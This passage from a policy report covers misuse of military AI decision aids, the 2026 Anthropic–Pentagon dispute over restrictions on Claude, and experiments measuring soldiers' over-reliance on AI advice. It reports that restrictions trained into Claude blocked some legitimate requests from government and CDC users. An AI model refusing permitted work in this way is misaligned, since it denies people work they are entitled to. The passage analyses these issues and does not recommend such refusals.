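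Militaries also change a tool's purpose officially. Maven began as a way to search drone video. According to Bateman and Manson, Cukor then pushed for a map on which a user could click a white dot and target its coordinates, a plan that divided his team. Developers later adapted Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese ships from drones. The software sometimes recognised a destroyer, but the effort partly failed because the algorithms were hard to fit to many kinds of drone. This was development work, not misuse, and the developers found the problems as they worked. An officer who repurposes a tool alone may discover such problems during a strike.

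Renaming an output can obscure a change in its purpose. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US staff passed locations to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a phrase meant to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Manson says the staff got in trouble anyway. The Ukrainians sometimes attacked only seconds after an American detection. An approval should therefore cover what recipients will do with the output, whatever the staff call it.

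### Putting official data into unapproved tools

An analyst who pastes a sensitive report into a private chatbot account gives official data to a company that may have no authority to hold it. The headquarters also has no copy of the prompt or the answer, which it would need to trace an error. Network records may show the transfer if the analyst used a government computer, but if the analyst used a home computer, the headquarters may have no evidence of it until the chatbot's text appears in a report.

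Vincent quotes a US official who pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. A twelvefold difference in speed would tempt many people to breach the rules by putting government data into a private account, though this official didn't admit to doing so. Another official in the same article refuses to see any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once. An order like that adds to the pressure on anyone whose approved tool is poor.

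Blocking outside services therefore works best when staff also have a good approved alternative. In August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Staff can use it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). People who handle classified material need an equally good tool on their own networks.

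Senior leaders also use unapproved tools, though a prominent example from March 2025 involved a chat app rather than AI. *White House, DOD deny that Hegseth leaked military secrets in chat app* (Robertson, 2025) reports that officials acknowledged top leaders had used a non-government group chat to coordinate before air strikes in Yemen. The White House and the Pentagon denied that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had leaked secrets.

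The Chinese ship incident of 2026 would also count as deliberate misuse if the analyst's chatbot turned out to be a forbidden tool rather than an approved one used carelessly.

### Citing the machine for a decision already made

A commander who has already decided to hit a warehouse can have the staff reword the query until the software recommends a strike. If the software wrongly recommends a strike 10 percent of the time and each query is independent, ten queries have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one such recommendation. Real queries are not fully independent, so the figure is only a rough guide. If the target folder holds only the last answer, a lawyer reviewing it will see a clear recommendation to strike but not the earlier answers that did not support one.

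The order of events can reveal deliberate misuse. For example, a full history might show nine refusals before an approval, or an aircraft assigned to the target before anyone had queried the software. The system should therefore record every query and answer, along with who asked and why, and show the approver how many times someone has asked. Staff should also write down the other evidence for a target before they see the software's answer, so that the commander can't present the output as the reason for a decision made earlier.

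Operators often repeat a query for innocent reasons. The first question may have been badly worded, or a new image may have arrived. A one-line explanation written at the time is better evidence of such a reason than one given months later.

### Using an approved system for an unlawful end

A user with a valid account can use a system for an illegal purpose even when it works perfectly. For example, an intelligence officer might use a tool for tracking foreign agents to follow a former partner. Accuracy figures would not reveal this misuse, but a search unconnected to any authorised task would. Users should therefore have to enter a task number, and someone outside the unit should compare a sample of searches with real tasks.

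Records are weaker evidence when a commander gave the illegal order, because the task may look properly authorised. Colleagues may be the only people who know the order was illegal. They need a way to report it outside their chain of command, and protection from reprisals if they do.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's demand

These controls depend on someone having decided which uses to forbid. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a supplier may have a say in that decision.

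According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, the military's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

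Anthropic said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

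The Pentagon objected mainly to giving a company a veto. Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. As evidence of the company's attitude, he cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

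On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

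Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September. He added that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

### What the courts have decided

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. The D.C. Circuit issued the second ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

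| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot access or change a model once the military has it | It trains restrictions into Claude, and these have blocked requests from government users |
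| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The two descriptions of Anthropic's control are compatible. The company can't switch off a model that the military is already running, but it shapes the next one. The majority reasoned that the military can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber", according to a blog summary of the opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The California court pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it. Tests can catch many unwanted restrictions, but probably not all of them.

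The judges in Washington also disagreed about whether motive matters. The majority held that whether the 2018 law applies depends on what a supplier does, regardless of why. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

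The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials supported the request in a brief, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that falls out of favour (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

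Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to buy Claude. The California court accepted that the military may choose its own supplier.

### Who should define misuse

The Pentagon has a strong claim to decide which lawful missions its forces carry out. It answers to an elected president and to Congress, while a company answers mainly to its owners. An officer also can't plan an operation around software that might refuse a task halfway through. A Lawfare analysis accepts the government's concern about reliability but finds serious legal problems with the designation.

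But an AI system can perform badly at a lawful use. Anthropic's argument on autonomous weapons largely concerned accuracy, and a supplier that has trained and tested a model may know its weaknesses better than the buyer does. Independent tests could settle much of that dispute, but not the one over surveillance, which is about whether the law protects Americans well enough. Congress is better suited to decide that, although a company can still decline to sell a product for a use it considers wrong.

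Punishing suppliers for their limits could also make them less candid, because a company that fears exclusion has less reason to tell the military in writing what its product can't safely do. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the 2018 law could be used to coerce contractors.

Anthropic's limits on use were a weak control because the company could not see the military's prompts. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the scoring system could not intervene. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only if someone inside the military had reported it.

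Restrictions trained into a model work without anyone monitoring its use, but they can block legitimate uses. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix.

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include the wording "any lawful use", which determines what the supplier may forbid. An officer can't tell from this wording whether a model approved for summarising reports is fit to rank targets, so each headquarters still has to write its own list of approved purposes.

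### Why intent is hard to prove

The Israeli units that reportedly accepted a listing in Lavender as proof may have been following orders, showing automation bias or knowingly breaking the army's rules. A log of approvals would look the same in all three cases.

The Anthropic litigation shows how hard it is to establish motive even with plenty of documents, and an investigator in a headquarters will seldom have as much evidence. Judge Rita Lin in California inferred retaliation from timing and inconsistent behaviour. The four-page memo justifying the Pentagon's actions came after two of the three actions she reviewed. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "we are very close here". But the D.C. Circuit majority looked at much the same events and concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term.

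Rules that forbid specific acts are easier to enforce than rules that forbid bad motives. An investigator doesn't need to know an officer's motive to check whether the officer put output from an unapproved tool into a target folder. Motive still matters when a commander decides how to respond to a violation.

Automatic monitoring won't establish whether a user is misusing a system deliberately. Suppose 100 of Maven's 100,000 users are doing so, and a monitoring program flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag those 90 users and 999 others, so only about 8 percent of the people flagged would be misusing Maven deliberately. A flag is therefore enough reason to ask a user what happened, but not enough to suspend them.

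A headquarters has to keep one record for investigating mistakes, shortcuts and crimes, because when someone makes an odd query, nobody yet knows which it is. The record must contain the exact input, the output and the software version so that an investigator can find errors. To find wrongdoing, the investigator also needs to know who made the query, what reason they gave and what they did with the answer.

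If the same record is used both to detect deliberate misuse and to learn from honest mistakes, staff who expect punishment for every odd entry will write as little as possible in the box for reasons, and the headquarters will learn less about those mistakes. The headquarters should promise in advance not to punish people who promptly report their own errors, but exclude deliberate breaches from that promise. Someone outside the unit should decide whether each case was an error or a deliberate breach.

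## Measuring reliance before a system is fielded

A headquarters can measure how its staff will rely on a decision aid before anyone uses it in an operation. The test has to record their decisions, because asking them how much they rely on the aid is not enough. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, which means their answers explained about 18 percent of the variation in what they did.

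### Answer first, then see the advice

In the most useful kind of test, an analyst looks at an image and answers "launcher" or "no launcher". The aid's answer then appears, and the analyst can keep or change their answer. The testers know what each image shows and make sure that some of the advice is wrong.

Trials in which the analyst and the aid agree reveal little. When the robot in the drone-strike experiment by Holbrook and colleagues agreed with participants, they kept their answer 98.8 percent of the time, as they probably would have done without a robot. The trials with a disagreement give two rates:

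- The *over-reliance rate* is the share of wrong advice that turns a right answer wrong. Testers count the trials in which the analyst was right at first and the aid was wrong, and work out how many ended with a wrong answer.
- The *under-use rate* is the share of right advice that fails to correct a wrong answer. Testers count the trials in which the analyst was wrong at first and the aid was right, and work out how many still ended with a wrong answer.

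Suppose a group of analysts judges 200 images, and the aid is wrong about 50 of them. The analysts' first answers are right 80 percent of the time.

| First answer | Advice | Trials | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The over-reliance rate is 12 out of 40, or 30 percent, and the under-use rate is 12 out of 30, or 40 percent. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the same trials but counts the successes, so its measures would be 70 and 60 percent.

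An analyst who always accepts the advice has an over-reliance rate of 100 percent and an under-use rate of zero. One who never accepts it has the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement averages 50 percent on both. In each case the two rates add up to 100 percent, because the analyst isn't distinguishing good advice from bad. The rates for the group in the table add up to 70 percent, so the group can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

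The test also measures how many of the aid's errors the analysts catch. They ended with the right answer on 28 of the 50 images where the aid was wrong, or 56 percent. If they did equally well with 1,000 real proposals, 50 of them wrong, they would miss 22 of the errors. Some of those misses would not involve over-reliance, because the analyst and the aid would have made the same mistake independently, as in the last row of the table. Only better evidence or better training in recognising launchers would help in those cases.

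### Why a single score misleads

Many experiments report only how often people switch to the aid's answer when they disagree with it, which does not show whether they were right to switch. The analysts in the table switched in 30 of 70 disagreements, or 43 percent. Another group could also switch 30 times but abandon 28 right answers and correct only two wrong ones, giving it an over-reliance rate of 70 percent and an under-use rate of 93 percent. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes measures of how much people rely on advice from measures of whether they should.

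Final accuracy is also a poor guide, because it depends on how often the testers set the aid to be wrong. The group in the table improved from 80 to 83 percent. If the aid had been wrong on only 5 percent of the images and the analysts' two rates had stayed the same, they would have reached about 90 percent without being any better at judging advice.

An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows the problem with combining the rates. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice increased the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, a change that only makes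 people accept more of it will still raise the overall score.

According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), some measures that force people to think before accepting advice reduce over-reliance but increase under-use. A contractor who reports only the drop in over-reliance may therefore miss that the staff have become worse at using the aid overall.

### The nine-country aircraft test

The largest experiment of this kind on a military task is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

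After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right.

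Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They argued that beginners in many subjects become overconfident, while people with no knowledge are wary and experts know the limits. The results fit that pattern. On an index combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it, people at the bottom had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. For familiarity alone, the chance rose from 19 to 29 percent and then fell to 22 percent.

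These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear, because they count every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or created one. The people in the middle may have over-relied on the AI more, or accepted more of its corrections. An appendix separates the two kinds of switch. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of these switches that were improvements rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased, which suggests that those with more background chose better when to switch. This share leaves out everyone who should have switched and didn't, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of under-use.

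The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions about AI fully correctly. The statistical models explain very little of the variation in decisions between people, so a headquarters can't use a quiz about AI to pick out the analysts who will over-rely on it and has to test them on the task instead.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken AI.

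That comparison is sound, but the percentages behind it need careful reading. They come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. The researchers reported that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, and that cadets "rejected" right advice in 44.4 percent and civilians in 45.1 percent.

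These percentages are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. Those totals appear to include every easy trial with AI advice, right or wrong. Each person had five easy trials, and about 44 or 45 percent of trials came with AI advice, which would give about 519 trials for the cadets and 1,580 for the civilians.

People can follow wrong advice only in trials where the advice is wrong, which was about half of them, so the relevant totals are roughly 258 trials for the cadets and 796 for the civilians. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times and the civilians 143 times, or about 8 and 18 percent. The researchers' own regression, which covers only trials with wrong advice, gives almost the same rates: 8.3 percent for cadets (margin 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for civilians (margin 15.0 to 21.3).

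Even these figures include people who had the wrong answer before they saw the wrong advice, so they are not quite over-reliance rates. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led cadets to abandon about 10 percent of their right answers and civilians about 35 percent.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
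|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of those with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| The same, as a share of those with wrong advice and a right first answer | about 10% | about 35% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all easy trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| The same, as a share of those with right advice | about 89% | about 90% |

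The last row shows a problem with the researchers' measure, which counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected right advice.

Most of the 229 "rejections" by cadets were probably cases of agreement. If all of them were real, the cadets must have begun with the wrong answer in at least 89 percent of the 258 trials with right advice. But the images were easy, and the same cadets had been right 77 percent of the time in practice. At that accuracy, they would have begun with a wrong answer in only about 59 of those trials, so in at least 170 of the "rejections" they probably agreed with the advice from the start.

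The study therefore doesn't show that cadets refuse good advice as often as civilians do, or that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. A fair count would include only the trials where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. By that measure, the cadets might be better or worse than the civilians at accepting corrections.

### Why the cadets did better

The evidence that cadets over-rely less is stronger, but it doesn't establish why. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias, but nobody tested the cadets before and after training. The gap between the groups remained after the regression controlled for background in AI, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. Background in AI made no measurable difference, which is some evidence against the idea that the cadets' knowledge of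 AI protected them.

Skill at the task is another possible explanation. A score of 52 percent on a choice between two answers is barely better than guessing, and a civilian who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to rely on an aid that supposedly can. Practice scores had no detectable effect in the regression, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The two groups also took the test in different years, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Chatbots became common in between, and people who had noticed one giving made-up answers may have become more careful. The researchers argue that the aircraft task itself didn't change and that the average person still knows little about AI. That is reasonable, but testing both groups in the same year would have ruled out an effect of timing. The civilians also came from nine countries.

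Cadets are not typical of the people who will use these systems. Horowitz said their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now." The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The sample included no colonels with 20 years of experience and no sergeants at the end of a night shift.

The test couldn't detect errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants gave only one answer, so the researchers could not tell whether people stopped looking when the aid gave no alert. In Skitka's experiment, people with an aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, so a test that covers only wrong recommendations may miss much of the danger.

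The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still undergoing testing. The researchers treat this difference as a sign of good judgement, and it was sensible given what the cadets knew, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases. Praise for a system can make even careful people rely on it more, whether or not the praise is deserved. Testers should therefore introduce the aid in the same words that the headquarters will use.

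### Different tasks give different rates

In the first drone-strike experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, 135 people reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. They switched far more often than the cadets did, although the advice was just as random.

The task probably explains much of the difference, because participants had to rely on their memory of a brief image. Those who deferred to the robot had initially been less confident (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who did not (66).

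*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a third experiment, in which 81 Australian officer cadets each watched 12 short films through the sight of a simulated remote gun. In each film, a stranger approached friendly troops with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Some films gave advice through labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

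The cadets could see for themselves what the stranger was holding, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be inaccurate. Dobos and colleagues accept that the warning may have led some cadets to ignore the labels. The margins of error are also wide enough that a larger experiment might have found a sizeable effect.

How much soldiers over-rely on AI depends on how well they can do the task alone, what they can check and what they know about the aid, so these results don't give a single rate. A vendor's low over-reliance rate from an aircraft-recognition test, for example, is weak evidence of how staff will treat a chatbot's summary of 40 intercepted calls.

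### How many trials are enough

If analysts start with the right answer and receive wrong advice in 60 independent trials, and never follow the advice, their true rate of over-reliance could still be almost 5 percent.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

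1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the analysts never gave in during 60 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 4.9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For samples of more than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends approximating this limit by dividing three by the number of trials. If the analysts gave in three times out of 60, the observed rate would be 5 percent, but the true rate could be as high as about 12 percent.

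The number of images needed is much larger than the number of useful trials, because most images produce no disagreement. The table assumes that analysts' first answers are right 80 percent of the time and that no analyst gives in to wrong advice.

| Over-reliance rate to rule out | Useful trials without a failure | Images needed if the aid is wrong 5% of the time | Images needed if it is wrong 25% of the time |
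|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 725 | 145 |
| 2% or more | 149 | 3,725 | 745 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 7,475 | 1,495 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 74,875 | 14,975 |

Testers will want to make the aid fail more often than it would in service, because this saves a great deal of time, but it can also change how analysts behave. Analysts who see the aid fail on one image in four will soon start checking it, which they may not do in service, when it fails on one in twenty. A good compromise is to run most of the test at the realistic error rate and a shorter part at a higher one. If analysts catch a much larger share of the errors in the shorter part, the testers should rely on the results from the realistic part.

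The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but ten trials by the same person are not. Suppose one analyst in five accepts everything the aid recommends, and the others never accept wrong advice. The true over-reliance rate is then 20 percent. If six analysts take ten trials each, there is a 26 percent chance that the group includes none of the uncritical ones, in which case the test will record no failures in 60 trials. With 60 analysts and one trial each, the chance of missing them all is close to zero. It is therefore better to test many people briefly than a few at length, and to report each person's results as well as the average.

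Comparing two versions of a system takes even more trials. Testers need about 200 useful trials with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the over-reliance rate from 20 to 10 percent. An exercise with a dozen staff officers and a few planted errors can reveal an obvious failure but is too small to establish that a new screen design works.

The headquarters should set its pass mark before seeing any results. If the aid makes 1,000 proposals with 50 errors, and the commander will accept at most ten uncaught errors, reviewers must catch at least 40 of the 50, or 80 percent. If their own first answers on those 50 cases are right 90 percent of the time, the over-reliance rate can't exceed about 11 percent.

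### What a field test has to add

Laboratory tests use short sessions, volunteers working alone and invented stakes. A field test should use the real software, recorded data and the staff who will operate the system. Testers should make sure that the errors they plant to measure reliance cannot reach a live target list.

Tests should use errors that the aid makes in practice. In the West Point and drone-strike experiments, the advice was wrong at random, so it was often wrong about cases that a person found easy. Real software tends to fail on blurred or unusual images, where analysts are also unsure and more likely to accept its advice. Tests with random errors may therefore underestimate over-reliance in the field. Testers also need a source other than the aid's own database to establish what each image shows.

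Evaluators should also include targets that the aid fails to flag, and compare how many of these the staff find with and without it. They should report wrong recommendations to strike separately from wrong recommendations to hold fire, because the two mistakes have very different consequences.

Asking analysts for their own answer first makes them think before they see the advice, which they may not do in service if the software's label is already on the screen. A second group should therefore use the system exactly as the headquarters plans to, while a third works without it. If the third group gets 15 percent of a set of images wrong, and the second gets 40 percent wrong when the aid mislabels those images from the start, the bad advice accounts for 25 percentage points of the second group's error rate.

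Four conditions from real operations need deliberate attention:

- Fatigue. The test should last a full shift, with planted errors in the first hour and the last, and some after a long run of good advice, when people are likely to have stopped checking.
- Time pressure. In the aircraft experiments, the harder rounds gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. A field test should keep the cases equally difficult and vary only the length of the queue, including one twice as long as planners expect.
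- Teams. The analyst, the targeting officer and the lawyer should handle the same case in their normal order, so that the testers can see whether each of them catches errors or the later two simply trust the first.
- Consequences. This is the hardest condition to reproduce. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants' decisions about a robot put a fictional cat at risk, and the researchers acknowledge that people might have chosen differently for a real pet. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but everyone knew that no child was in danger.

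Real stakes could make people check more carefully or make them more eager to share the blame with a machine. No ethical test can settle which effect is stronger. Testers can get closer to real conditions by using live exercises, in which real aircraft fly and a senior officer asks the staff to defend their decisions. They can also avoid telling participants which session contains errors, since a warning like the one the Australian cadets received may make people more alert.

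A good result applies only to the software, staff and task that the headquarters tested. If the supplier replaces the model, as happened with the language model inside Maven in 2026, the new one will make different mistakes, and the headquarters has to repeat the test with those mistakes.

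## Designing displays and workflows that support checking

If a test shows that staff accept too many wrong recommendations, designers can change when the advice appears, what it shows and how much work it takes to accept or reject it. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from medicine, office work and online volunteers. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments, 11 on healthcare and only five on national security.

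### Judging before seeing the advice

An analyst who sees the software's label "launcher" before looking at an image may look only for signs of a launcher. A judge-first workflow hides the software's answer until the analyst has recorded their own.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar ideas on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. In some conditions, its advice and an explanation appeared immediately, while in others participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice. The table shows how well they picked out the ingredient.

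| | No advice | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people think first reduced over-reliance without lowering overall accuracy. They still did much worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, and they rated the system as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). The three methods had similar effects, so the experiment doesn't establish that answering first works better than a simple pause. A 30-second pause for each of 340 targets, the daily average in the Iran war, would take almost three hours of staff time. Such pauses would be practical at a large headquarters but not for a crew facing a missile.

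Judging before seeing the AI's answer can also make people cling to their own. Romeo and Conti describe a study of radiologists and cardiologists in which seeing the AI's answer first improved accuracy overall but misled the doctors more when the AI was wrong. Doctors who judged first tended to stick with their own view if the AI disagreed, and to trust it too much if it agreed.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found similar stubbornness in ten datasets from medicine and other civilian tasks. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected its wrong advice 80 percent of the time but accepted its right advice only 34 percent of the time. The researchers propose that a person and the AI answer separately and that, if their answers differ, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. By recombining existing answers, they calculated that this would raise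 accuracy by 4.45 percentage points. The second person would be needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

That would be a poor rule for approving strikes, because accuracy rose by about 10 points when the AI was right and fell by about 12 when it was wrong. Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 proposed targets, 770 of them correct. The staff would approve about 80 more correct targets and 27 more wrong ones than with ordinary advice. The rule would therefore do net harm if a wrong strike is more than about three times as bad as a missed target. A headquarters could keep the separate judgements but, when they conflict, require new evidence instead of using a casting vote.

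Judging first is harder when a language model is summarising text. An analyst can judge an image in seconds, but to judge 40 intercepted messages they would have to read them all, which is the work a summary is meant to save. A practical compromise is to hide the summary in one in 20 cases, chosen at random, and compare the analyst's conclusion with the model's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before they see a model's output, but leaves open whether this would reduce over-reliance or reinforce their mistakes.

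### Explanations, sources and contrary evidence

Software that explains its advice can make people more likely to accept that advice, whether it is right or wrong, even though designers often add explanations to reduce over-reliance. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered factual questions with help from a language model. The table shows how often they agreed with the model's answers.

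| What the model gave | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| All three | 80% | 77% |

People often agreed with wrong answers shown without links or explanations because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Links to sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit in rejecting wrong answers.

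Participants opened a source in only 22 to 28 percent of cases. Sources helped partly because some contradicted the model's answer, and 45 participants said they had gone against the answer for that reason. If a recommendation were based on an outdated record, a link to that record would not contradict it.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment closer to military work. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an aid that was right 75 percent of the time. A detailed display of the aid's reasoning helped them accept correct advice more often and decide faster. They did not reject wrong advice more often, even though the display revealed the aid's mistakes, such as a weather factor it had left out. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that operators were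 no more accurate when they could choose how much reasoning to see than when the display was fixed.

Some explanations reduce over-reliance. Romeo and Conti cite a maze-solving experiment with 731 people and argue that explanations help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. In targeting, an arrow pointing to a vehicle's fourth axle gives the analyst something to check quickly, unlike the statement "activity consistent with a missile unit".

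Showing the case against a recommendation has had mixed results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested an AI that classified product reviews as positive or negative and, when its confidence was low, highlighted the strongest sentence against its own answer. Online workers followed its low-confidence advice less, but their final accuracy did not improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people a model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right, but the 5.3-point rise when it was wrong could be due to chance. A second guess from the same model is therefore a weak safeguard. A photograph that conflicts with the recommendation might work better, because the analyst can examine it, but neither experiment tested that.

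### Confidence scores

A confidence score could help analysts decide which recommendations to check first, but it can mislead them if it is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 126 people identified cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The study's measure of over-reliance was 28 percent when the AI's average confidence was also 70 percent, and rose to 41 percent when the researchers raised the average confidence to 80 percent without changing the AI's accuracy. When they lowered it to 60 percent, under-use rose from 73 to 83 percent.

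Only about a quarter of the people shown misleading scores noticed the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants when the AI was overconfident. Those participants followed less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its right advice, and were not measurably more accurate.

Showing users an accurate confidence score may not improve their decisions. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that showing an AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-use, and did not improve performance. In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment, advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90 percent of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60 percent of the time. Students rejected more of the less confident advice, whether it was right or wrong, and performed no better overall. Pilots in an older experiment on aircraft icing benefited from confidence information,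 but there the low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time. A score is most useful when it separates good advice from bad that sharply.

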